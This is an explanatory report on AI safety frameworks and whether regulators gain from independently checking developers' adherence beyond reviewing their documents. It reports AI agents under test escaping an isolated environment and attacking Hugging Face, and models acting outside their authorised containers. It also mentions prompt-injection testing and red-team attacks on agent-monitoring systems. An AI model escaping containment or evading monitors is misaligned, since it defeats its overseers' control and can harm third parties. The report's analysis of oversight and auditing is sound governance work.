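# Whether Checking Adherence to AI Safety Frameworks Adds Safety Beyond Reviewing Safety Documents

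## Safety frameworks, the documents regulators receive, and what an adherence assessment is

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out how it will identify, measure and reduce severe risks from those models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and a loss of human control over the system. For each major release, the developer also writes a model report, which gives the model's risk assessment, its safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing it. The European Union and several American states now have rules that call for both documents. People still disagree about whether anyone should separately check that the developer did what it wrote down.

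OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows what an adherence assessment would check. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, the company promises that covered models will go through a suite of evaluations before deployment to estimate whether their risks have reached a new tier. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report released with the model, contains a long series of test results and the finding that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the level of cyber capability the company calls Critical.

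An official who reads the card sees scores and descriptions of tests, but not the tests themselves. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, an evaluation of how models handle health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. HealthBench has little to do with catastrophic risk, and publishing corrections is good practice. But the card had shown the wrong values for nineteen days, and they looked no different from correct ones. The official can take OpenAI's word, ask questions, or have someone check the records.

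### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks that companies have published. It comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023. Most of the frameworks start from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection. Developers run evaluations to check whether a model is getting close to a threshold. Once a model passes one, the developer must have two kinds of protection: safeguards on use, such as filters and monitoring, and security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and use to run the model. Decision rules specify when the company must hold a model back and who decides. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older, voluntary document, leadership can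 approve or reject internal advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

METR found safeguards on use in all twelve frameworks and security for model weights in eleven, but thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. The omission matters for any later check because a developer can run a promised test so weakly that a dangerous model appears safe.

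METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, is a precisely written example of how the parts of a framework fit together. A model reaches its cyber threshold when it can solve, half the time, offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must have security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. An outsider with access to the company's records could tell whether the developer had met nearly every requirement.

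Real frameworks are looser. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from external experts and that it may run lighter evaluations "from time to time", and it is hard to imagine how it could breach either sentence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies hedged significant actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate". The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, since those older industries have had decades to work out their practices. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, not what they did. The finding most relevant to adherence is that many commitments are so vague that an outsider would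 struggle to determine whether the company had kept them.

### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In that version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary protections in place, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined later.

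A company can also rewrite its own voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under the new text, the company would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Conduct that would have broken the 2023 promise could therefore comply with the 2026 version. Any adherence check measures a company against the text in force at the time, which the company itself chooses.

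Legislators built on these documents. Companies that sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to writing a framework, implementing it and giving an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

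As a result, a company may now have two frameworks. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) describes the voluntary Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The "Critical" finding for Astra was made under the voluntary framework, while the legal one uses numbered tiers. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Critical means that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance. The legal framework's top level, Tier 3, describes much the same ability. But an official has to match Critical to Tier 3 before asking whether OpenAI kept the promise that matters legally.

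### What a regulator holds

Documentation review means that a regulator reads the material it receives and asks follow-up questions, without separately checking the developer's conduct. The regulator can receive five kinds of material.

| Material | Who writes it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | What the company promised, and under what conditions |
| Model report | The developer, sometimes with outside testers' reports attached | The tests, results and safeguards the company reports for one model, and why it went ahead |
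| Incident reports | The developer | Failures that the company noticed and judged reportable |
| Whistleblower reports | An employee | Conduct that one person saw and thought wrong or dangerous |
| Answers to questions | The developer | The company's account of a point the regulator already knew to raise |

The model report is the most informative of these documents. Under the Code, a developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and describe how it ran the tests. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples help officials judge what a score means. If they show that the model barely attempted the task,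 for example, a low score is weak evidence that it can't do the task. However, the developer still runs the tests and draws the samples itself.

California requires a less detailed document, called a "transparency report", which is made public. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists its contents, which include the model's intended uses and, for large developers, the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, with results. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their own models, by default every three months. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

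Only the whistleblower's report comes from someone who does not speak for the company. It is also the document regulators can least count on receiving, because it exists only if an employee saw the problem, recognised it and took the personal risk of reporting it. California bars retaliation against covered employees who make these reports. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought European protection for whistleblowers was too weak, and in July 2025 they urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for anonymous reports about AI.

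Even when a regulator's questions have legal force, what it learns depends on how fully the company chooses to answer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted correspondence. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and commissioned a separate independent one. No court has tested the allegations. One of them, reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, is that OpenAI assured the public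 of strict controls and constant oversight during testing while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. This is effectively a dispute about adherence, because the state denies that OpenAI's testing matched the company's description of it.

### Four questions about one release

People often ask whether a release like Astra's was "safe" or "compliant" and mean quite different things by it.

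An adherence assessment checks whether a developer did what it committed to do in its safety framework. For Astra, a checker would want to know whether OpenAI ran the whole suite before deployment, and on the version it then released. The framework also commits OpenAI to comparing results with performance levels fixed in advance, so the checker would want to know whether the company wrote those levels down before the scores came in. OpenAI can state the answers in a model report, but only dated internal records can confirm them. The system card has one passage about adherence, in which OpenAI reports that some internal workloads did not comply with its new safeguards for Astra and that it paused them until they did. The passage does not give the number of workloads or how long they had been running.

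An adequacy assessment checks whether a company's framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptable. One of the four risk categories in OpenAI's framework is harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. For that category, the company considers monitoring after release a better tool than evaluations before it. OpenAI could therefore follow its framework fully and still release Astra without testing it for manipulation, and an adherence assessment would find no violation. An adequacy assessment would examine whether that choice is sensible. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of review for this reason.

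In an external evaluation, outsiders test the model itself to find out whether it is dangerous. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, worked with OpenAI to test whether Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. In August OpenAI also said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model's capabilities. These tests measure Astra, not OpenAI's conduct. A large gap between an outsider's scores and the developer's own could raise suspicion and would need explaining. But finding that a model is harmless or dangerous does not show whether its developer ran all the tests it promised.

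Whether OpenAI obeyed the law and whether it adhered to its safety framework are overlapping but different questions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so breaking a promise can also break the law, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI could also run every promised test and still break the law by reporting an incident late. SB 53 probably doesn't require OpenAI to keep promises that appear only in its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

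### Who does the checking

"Assessment" can mean a few hours' review by the company's own lawyers or an investigation backed by subpoenas, and much of the dispute depends on which of these people have in mind.

In a self-assessment, the developer's own staff do the checking. The Code calls for signatories to do one at least once a year, covering both adequacy and adherence. OpenAI's framework includes a related commitment to draft and carry out a plan to correct any non-adherence the company finds. Self-assessments are useful because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, the people who implement a framework know things that almost everyone else doesn't, including the board, senior managers and most other employees. A board can learn from a self-assessment that a team skipped a step, but a regulator receives only another document written by the developer.

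In a third-party compliance review, an outside body answers the same question, usually by agreement with the developer, which pays for the work and decides how much the reviewer may see. By 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. An audit is more formal. The auditor works to stated criteria, often because a law requires it, and the result normally carries a higher level of assurance. Illinois chose audits, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says auditors will confirm whether developers comply with their own published frameworks.

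Some outside reviews test safeguards rather than adherence. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, finding several new vulnerabilities. Those attacks tested whether the safeguards work, which is closer to assessing adequacy. Such access depends largely on the company's consent, although Anthropic has given part of that control to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

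Unlike both of these, state inspection does not require the developer's agreement. An inspector with the right powers can demand logs, question staff and compare their accounts, without the risk of losing a client over the result. However, the Californian subpoenas suggest that these powers do not guarantee that an inspector will have the necessary knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that external assessments of compliance with frameworks were still limited, partly because most frameworks were recent and little public information was available. It also found that there were no standardised external audits.

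There are three positions on what, if anything, regulators should add to document review. Some people think the documents are enough, because a regulator that reads them closely, asks questions and can punish false statements would gain too little from a separate adherence check to justify its cost. Others think adherence needs an independent check because the developer writes nearly everything the regulator reads. A third group thinks regulators should first ask whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it exactly.

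## The view that documentation is enough

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) is the clearest statement of this view by a frontier developer. Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, certify that they are following it, and publish a system card with each release. Lying about compliance would be illegal, but the proposal did not include checks by anyone outside the company.

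Anthropic changed its position less than a year later. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in the same month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the blueprint calls for yearly independent audits that cover, among other things, whether a developer implemented its framework. Both companies also endorsed the Illinois audit law.

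The opposition in Illinois came from trade associations, which mostly argued that audits were premature. Even they don't quite hold that documents will always be enough. The strongest case for relying on documents alone therefore combines arguments from several groups, some of which would reject parts of it.

### A second report would repeat the first

The duplication argument is that a separate report on whether a developer followed its framework would probably repeat most of what the developer already has to write. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer's transparency report must cover risk assessments and their results, and summarise the other steps the company took to fulfil its framework for that model. This is very nearly an adherence report, so an official who had read it would learn little from a separate one.

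This argument works well against self-assessments of adherence that reach the regulator only as another company document, but much less well against checks that use different evidence. Suppose a model report states that the company ran its full set of cyber tests on the version it released. A second company report would repeat the claim. A checker with access to the company's systems would compare the test dates and the model version tested with those of the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits, lists other things that public information rarely reveals, such as the exact conditions of a test and whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

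California also lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Khan objects that similar categories in OpenAI's blueprint could cover almost anything, and that the same company writes the framework, writes the report and decides what to leave out.

But Khan's remedy is mostly better documentation. Lawmakers would set what reports must contain and when they are due, require companies to file a confidential unredacted copy with a regulator, and appoint someone to settle disputes over redactions. Khan adds that a yearly audit against the company's own framework wouldn't solve the problem, because the auditor would check compliance, not whether the report was complete. This partly supports the defenders of documents, since a regulator that lacks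 the full text should probably ask for it before paying for anything more elaborate.

### Punishing false statements

If a company can be taken to court for lying, it has a reason to write truthfully, and a regulator can rely more on the company's documents. Anthropic's 2025 proposal relied on this reasoning. The company argued that a specific ban on lying about compliance would trigger existing whistleblower protections and focus enforcement on deliberate misconduct.

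California's SB 53 similarly forbids a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The threat of a penalty keeps a report honest only if four conditions hold. The company must have made a claim precise enough to be false. Whoever writes or signs it must know it is false or be able to find out. An outsider must have a realistic chance of learning the truth and proving it. Finally, the penalty multiplied by that chance must exceed what the company gains from the lie.

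An outright lie about a major test meets these conditions fairly well. If a company claimed to have run its biological evaluations and hadn't, the people who should have run them would know. SB 53 bars retaliation against them for reporting it and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Such a lie would work only if several people stayed silent, and most companies would be foolish to count on that.

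The threat of punishment can't make people correct an honest mistake they haven't noticed. OpenAI published the wrong HealthBench scores for Astra, which could have happened without anyone lying. SB 53 exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who signs without asking anyone might not meet the reasonableness requirement, so a careful company would check its own adherence before signing. Liability can improve accuracy, but it does so by pushing the company to assess itself.

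The threat fails when a commitment is worded vaguely. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, in which the company says it "may also solicit external expert input" before some final decisions. A company that consulted no outside experts could still truthfully say it had kept that commitment.

The hardest condition to meet is that someone must discover the lie. If a company had, say, a 10% chance of being caught and would then pay the full $1 million, its expected fine would be $100,000. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and such a company takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The fine alone would not deter a lie that brought a profitable release forward by even a few days. Damage to the company's reputation could cost far more, but only if someone found out.

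SB 53 may also weaken the incentive to confess, because breaking the framework is itself a violation, with the same maximum penalty as lying about it. A company that skipped a promised test risks one fine if it admits this, and two if it claims to have run the test and is found out. On fines alone, and assuming the attorney general always wins the maximum, lying has the higher expected cost only when the chance of discovery is above one half. The real threshold is probably lower, since the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and the attorney general could go easy on a company that came forward. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that the law makes admitting a violation less expensive than lying about it.

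Documentation review does little to raise the odds of discovery, because a false statement about a test can look just like a true one. Follow-up questions help when an answer contradicts something the regulator already has. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI itself had disclosed the incident. Occasional inspections would raise the odds directly, and the regulator wouldn't have to inspect every company for all of them to take the possibility seriously. The deterrence argument is therefore most convincing when the regulator does some adherence checking in addition to reviewing documents.

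In its later Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) still wants developers to face civil penalties for material misrepresentation when they certify each year to a government agency that they have complied with their safety frameworks. But it also says that self-assessment is not enough and wants an independent evaluator to review each developer's risk report.

Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would judge the report's information, reasoning and redactions, and say whether they agreed with its conclusions about risk, but would not have to check whether the company followed its framework. For adherence, the plan still relies mainly on the company's certification and the penalty for lying.

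### Scarce time

In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testimony for the trade association NetChoice, Bos (2026) argued that each dollar spent on compliance is a dollar not spent on AI capabilities and safety research. Grouping the two kinds of research weakens the argument, because taking money from capabilities research to fund an audit doesn't make the public less safe, though the public may lose something else.

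A better version of the argument is that reviews take staff away from testing, because the people who can explain a company's cyber evaluations to a reviewer are often the people who run them. Homewood and colleagues, who favour third-party reviews, accept that they take a lot of time. Managers must negotiate the terms, lawyers may need to supervise what the reviewer sees, and records scattered across teams prolong the work. Some of this work stays the same however small the review is, so it burdens small companies most. A company can reduce it by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and by doing an internal review first to find and fix obvious gaps.

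Bos also warned about harm to startups, but the Illinois audit applies only to large frontier developers, so most startups would never face it. Khan argues more carefully that the audits and compulsory testing in OpenAI's federal blueprint would burden a startup just as it grew into a frontier company.

Regulators have the same shortage. An agency with only a few people who understand biological evaluations would waste their time by having them check the dates on approval forms, but someone with ordinary audit training could do that, leaving the specialists to judge whether the tests were any good. Khan also notes that the debate in the United States concerns only about five frontier labs, few enough that government staff might assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

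The strength of the time argument depends on the size of the review. A short check on a few important promises might displace very little safety work, while a broad audit of every procedure could displace a lot. Before requiring a broad audit, a regulator would need to know how much work it would displace and what it was likely to find.

### Immature methods

This is the argument industry groups make most often. The Illinois bill would require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bos said that neither such standards nor auditors to apply them exist for frontier AI safety, yet companies would have to hire these auditors or risk penalties of up to $3 million. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) made a similar complaint and urged Illinois to wait for results from California and New York. In a veto request a week after the testimony, Bos asked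 the governor to at least remove the audit clause and leave the rest of the bill.

In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, points to Virginia and Connecticut as states that chose to study the question first. Virginia told its technology department to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist, how to judge safeguards, and whether the state could license independent verifiers. CCIA wants Illinois to answer questions like these before it requires anyone to buy an audit.

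These groups represent technology companies and have an interest in fewer obligations. But supporters of audits concede most of the facts. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist, and that there are no agreed criteria detailed enough to support it. Outside assessors still spend most of their effort testing models and much less examining how companies make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues also warn that demanding the impossible encourages auditors and companies to cut corners.

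An early mandate could lock in bad methods. Auditors facing a deadline need a checklist, and they will tend to fill it with whatever they can measure now. Companies then design their records around the checklist. A year later the tests may be out of date, but companies have already paid to comply with them, and a committee has to agree to any change. Anthropic rejected rigid government standards in its 2025 proposal for much the same reason, arguing that evaluation methods become outdated within months.

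However, this danger depends greatly on what the auditor has to judge. Deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon involves unsettled science, while checking whether a company ran its listed tests before release mainly involves records. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the Illinois audit on this ground, calling it relatively modest because the auditor compares a company with its own framework. Such a rule also lets methods improve without new legislation, because when a company replaces a test in its framework with a better one, the auditor checks the better one.

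The same difficulty arises wherever a promise requires judgement. An auditor can tell whether a safeguard was running on the release date, but needs some standard to decide whether it was "adequate". Bos asked how an auditor could certify under the Illinois bill that a risk was not "unreasonable" when the bill didn't define the word. NYU Stern agrees that auditors can't meaningfully check vague commitments and wants companies to write more concrete ones.

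NYU Stern and Bos also disagree about timing. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, which NYU Stern considers enough time to prepare, and it expects the mandate to draw auditors into the field. Bos objects that the law creates no route to the missing standards. Both are partly right. A deadline gives auditors future customers, but it doesn't supply the standards. A feasibility study, however, may find hardly any auditors, and a second study could easily find the same if no one has to buy an audit.

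A law can require less at first. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They place the best current work at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. Initially requiring the first level would build on work assessors have already done. If lawmakers expected auditors to be able to rule out deception by 2028, the trade associations' objection would be hard to answer.

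### The Frontier Model Forum's account of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' own industry body, has also described the field as young. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use, or are considering using, outside assessors and divides the work into three functions.

The first, confirmation, means examining the developer's own assessment. Outsiders may rerun tests, usually those with surprising or safety-critical results or scores close to a threshold. They may review the method, such as whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. They may also check the company's whole argument, from test results to release decision, for weak steps such as treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety.

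In robustness work, outsiders apply their own methods. They might design new tests of a model's abilities or attack its safeguards as a criminal would. In supplementation, outsiders help the company with its testing, which doesn't necessarily involve checking its claims. A biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company's staff don't know how to design, or outsiders might add capacity during a busy period.

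The Forum writes that these assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. It is comparing outside assessment with a company's internal work, which outsiders could not take over anyway, so the quotation should not be used as the industry's case against compulsory adherence checks. The Forum also states that the report does not cover regulatory compliance assessments or broader AI auditing, and it therefore takes no position in the report on whether regulators should require an adherence assessment.

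The Frontier Model Forum's practical observations support both sides. It found few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments, and their methods differ enough to make results hard to compare. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and a complete record of the original procedure, which outsiders often struggle to get. These problems support caution about mandates.

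But the Forum also reports that rerunning tests often reveals subtle problems, including errors in how the developer ran them. It warns that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work rather than how they work in practice. It also says confirmation can be used to check whether a developer's evaluations met the company's internal requirements. When those requirements come from the safety framework, this check is in effect a small adherence assessment.

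### A pass that misleads

A favourable assessment can leave people worse informed if they trust it too much. Homewood and colleagues describe how a reviewer might wrongly pass a company: reviewers want to keep large clients, employees may withhold what they know, and vague promises can turn the review into box-ticking. Bos and CCIA similarly fear that an audit could give the appearance of accountability without providing it.

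A correct audit finding can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds a company's best-known product well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier system elsewhere in the company. The company might also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the auditor leaves. In their view, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose 20 of 100 developers have seriously broken their frameworks, and an audit catches half of them without wrongly accusing any others. Ninety companies pass, including ten that have broken their frameworks. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a serious breach from 20% to about 11%, which is useful but still leaves a substantial risk. If the audit catches only one offender in ten, the chance after a pass is still about 18%. The regulator learns almost nothing from that audit, and the audit does harm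 if the regulator acts as though the chance were close to zero.

Company documents can create false assurance too, because under documentation review the developer signs its own certificate of compliance. But officials presumably discount a company's praise of its own conduct, and they may discount an independent auditor's praise much less. A weak audit could therefore be more dangerous than a weak self-certification, even when it catches slightly more problems.

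Auditors can limit the problem by stating what they examined, what the company withheld and how much confidence the evidence supports. Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to lapse automatically when an assumption behind it stops being true. Homewood and colleagues would let reviewers report that they couldn't determine whether the company had kept a promise, which is often the accurate finding when the promise is vague. Regulators can help too by continuing to read model reports and ask questions after a company passes. A poor audit would still waste money, but the regulator would be less likely to miss a breach that it could have caught from the documents alone.

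## The view that adherence needs its own independent check

Supporters of an independent check point out that a document's author decides what to leave out, and the reader can't see what is missing. Suppose a model report describes nine cyber tests. The company may have run only those nine, or it may have run a tenth that went badly or that it considered uninformative. The report would read the same in every case. A regulator would notice the missing test only if the framework had named it, and a promise of "a suite of evaluations" doesn't name any.

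Regulators can ask a company questions, but the company also writes the answers. After Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models in July 2026, Congressman Greg Casar wrote to ask about them. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), the company didn't release the logs he had requested or fully answer most of his questions. One question it left open was how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, the isolated environment meant to hold it.

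An independent checker with access to a company's systems can decide which logs to open, rather than relying on the samples the developer chose for its model report. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should compare a company's public and private documents and draw adverse conclusions when it refuses access without a good reason.

Bringing in an outside reviewer doesn't solve the problem unless the reviewer's job includes checking for omissions. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it noted that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not review whether it was appropriate to leave it out of the report.

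### What a review could achieve

Homewood and colleagues make the fullest case for third-party compliance reviews. They wrote mainly for companies considering a voluntary review, though they think much of their analysis may apply to compulsory ones.

The most important benefit they claim is that companies would keep more of their promises. Staff who expect someone to check their records have a reason to keep them properly, and Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they anticipated an audit. Evidence from other industries would have to show how far this applies to whole firms. An outsider may also notice a lapse that people inside the company no longer notice. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

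A review also gives outsiders a more believable account than the company's own. Rival developers may be as important an audience for it as governments and customers. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, and Anthropic's revised pledge on dangerous models also depends on what its rivals do. A company with good evidence that its rivals are keeping their safeguards in place has less reason to weaken its own. This works only if the rivals' frameworks are strong enough that following them is reassuring.

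The third benefit is that an independent check informs people inside the company. A board that receives the reviewer's full report can consider any broken commitments before approving a release, and employees on other projects could read a lightly redacted copy under a confidentiality agreement. A self-assessment can provide some of this information for less money. An outside reviewer helps most when the problem lies with the managers who would otherwise decide what the board hears.

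### Choosing the reviewer

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms, organisations that evaluate AI models, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. None has everything a compliance review needs. The Big Four know how to run such reviews and handle secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models, but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025.

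Law firms are skilled at interviewing staff, and in many jurisdictions attorney-client privilege can protect what they find. Homewood and colleagues count this protection as an advantage. It is one for the company, but it could be a serious drawback for a regulator, because the company might use the privilege to withhold the findings.

They prefer a team, usually an accounting firm that subcontracts the technical work to an evaluation organisation. The company then deals with one firm, although it can be unclear who is responsible if the team misses something.

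### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers can draw on four kinds of information. OpenAI's promise to compare Astra's test results with performance levels set in advance illustrates how the four kinds differ.

- **Structural information** describes how the company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives and signed statements by managers. From these, a reviewer could learn which team sets the performance levels and whether management claims that it set them in time.
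- **Procedural information** covers how staff put policies into practice, through internal reports, process documents, approval emails and request tickets. Here the reviewer could find the document that set the levels and the date on which someone approved it.
- **Operational information** comes from talking to people and watching them work. An engineer might mention in an interview, for example, that the team changed a level after an early test run.
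- **Technical information** comes from the models and the systems around them. The logs would show when the first test began, and the reviewer could compare that time with the approval date.

Structural information is the easiest to hand over and the least likely to reveal a broken promise. In a 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR used internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. This is much more than a regulator usually sees, but Anthropic still supplied all of it.

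*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that evaluators work in the developer's offices, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments. The evaluators could read documents, question staff and test systems directly, then follow up when the results didn't match.

Even investigators working on site can lack full access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI in July and August 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI agreed to extra visits, and the work took six days instead of the planned two.

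Anthropic has since offered more access. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described embedded evaluators as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic chooses its evaluators.

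### Turning a promise into controls

A reviewer can't check whether a developer kept a promise until someone decides what would count as keeping it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' frameworks, quotes a typical promise from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework: "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness." In an older, more specific text, Anthropic envisaged a sample-based audit and periodic attacks by recognised experts. The newer sentence doesn't specify how often testing happens or whether a colleague from another team counts as independent.

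Homewood and colleagues suggest translating such sentences into a control framework, a list of specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. The company first states the outcome each commitment should achieve. It then identifies the controls that already serve that outcome, and designs and implements any that are missing. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls for each outcome and records any deviations or doubts.

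The list for Anthropic's sentence might look like this, where "security measures" means things like a rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights.

| Control | Evidence the reviewer would check |
|---|---|
| The company keeps a list of its security measures, each with a named owner and a test due every three months | The list, its edit history and interviews with some of the owners |
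| Someone tests each measure on schedule | Test logs for 20 measures that the reviewer picks at random |
| Someone outside the team that runs a measure reviews the test results | The organisation chart, the signed reviews and direct enquiries to any outside firm involved |
| The owner fixes a measure that fails within 30 days and tests it again | Tickets for all failed tests in the past year, and logs of the repeat tests |

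If the company had skipped the tests for one measure in ten, a random sample of 20 measures from a long list would include at least one skipped measure about 88% of the time, while a random sample of five would do so about 41% of the time. These figures would not apply if the company picked the sample, because it could leave out the measures it had skipped.

The method's first step is weak because the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls. It could define "regularly" as every two years and then pass easily. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the criteria themselves. A regulator could also ask for the list of controls along with the result, which would at least show how the company interprets its own words.

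A company can also carry out every control without achieving the outcome the controls are meant to produce. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. Their controls include naming two people to monitor it and holding a meeting after each release. A team could do both and still fail to notice that the argument no longer holds. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2025 commitment to outside reviews had this limit because it covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

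Reviewers can skip the control list and grade each sentence of the framework directly. This costs less, and outsiders can easily match the results to the framework. But two competent reviewers could look at the same records and disagree about whether the company had complied with a sentence as loose as Anthropic's.

### After the reviewer finds a problem

Suppose the company tested only 14 of the 20 measures on schedule. It could carry on as normal while it fixes the problem, but it would have little reason to hurry. It could instead delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies with everything, but then a late signature on a minor form would hold up a release. Homewood and colleagues' intermediate option is to delay those actions only until the company complies in key areas that it named before the review.

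The intermediate option seems the most sensible, but it has a loophole, because Homewood and colleagues would let the company choose which findings it agrees with before deciding where it has failed to comply. They also warn that a company eager to release a model may fix a problem inadequately. A reviewer who stays or returns can test whether the fix worked.

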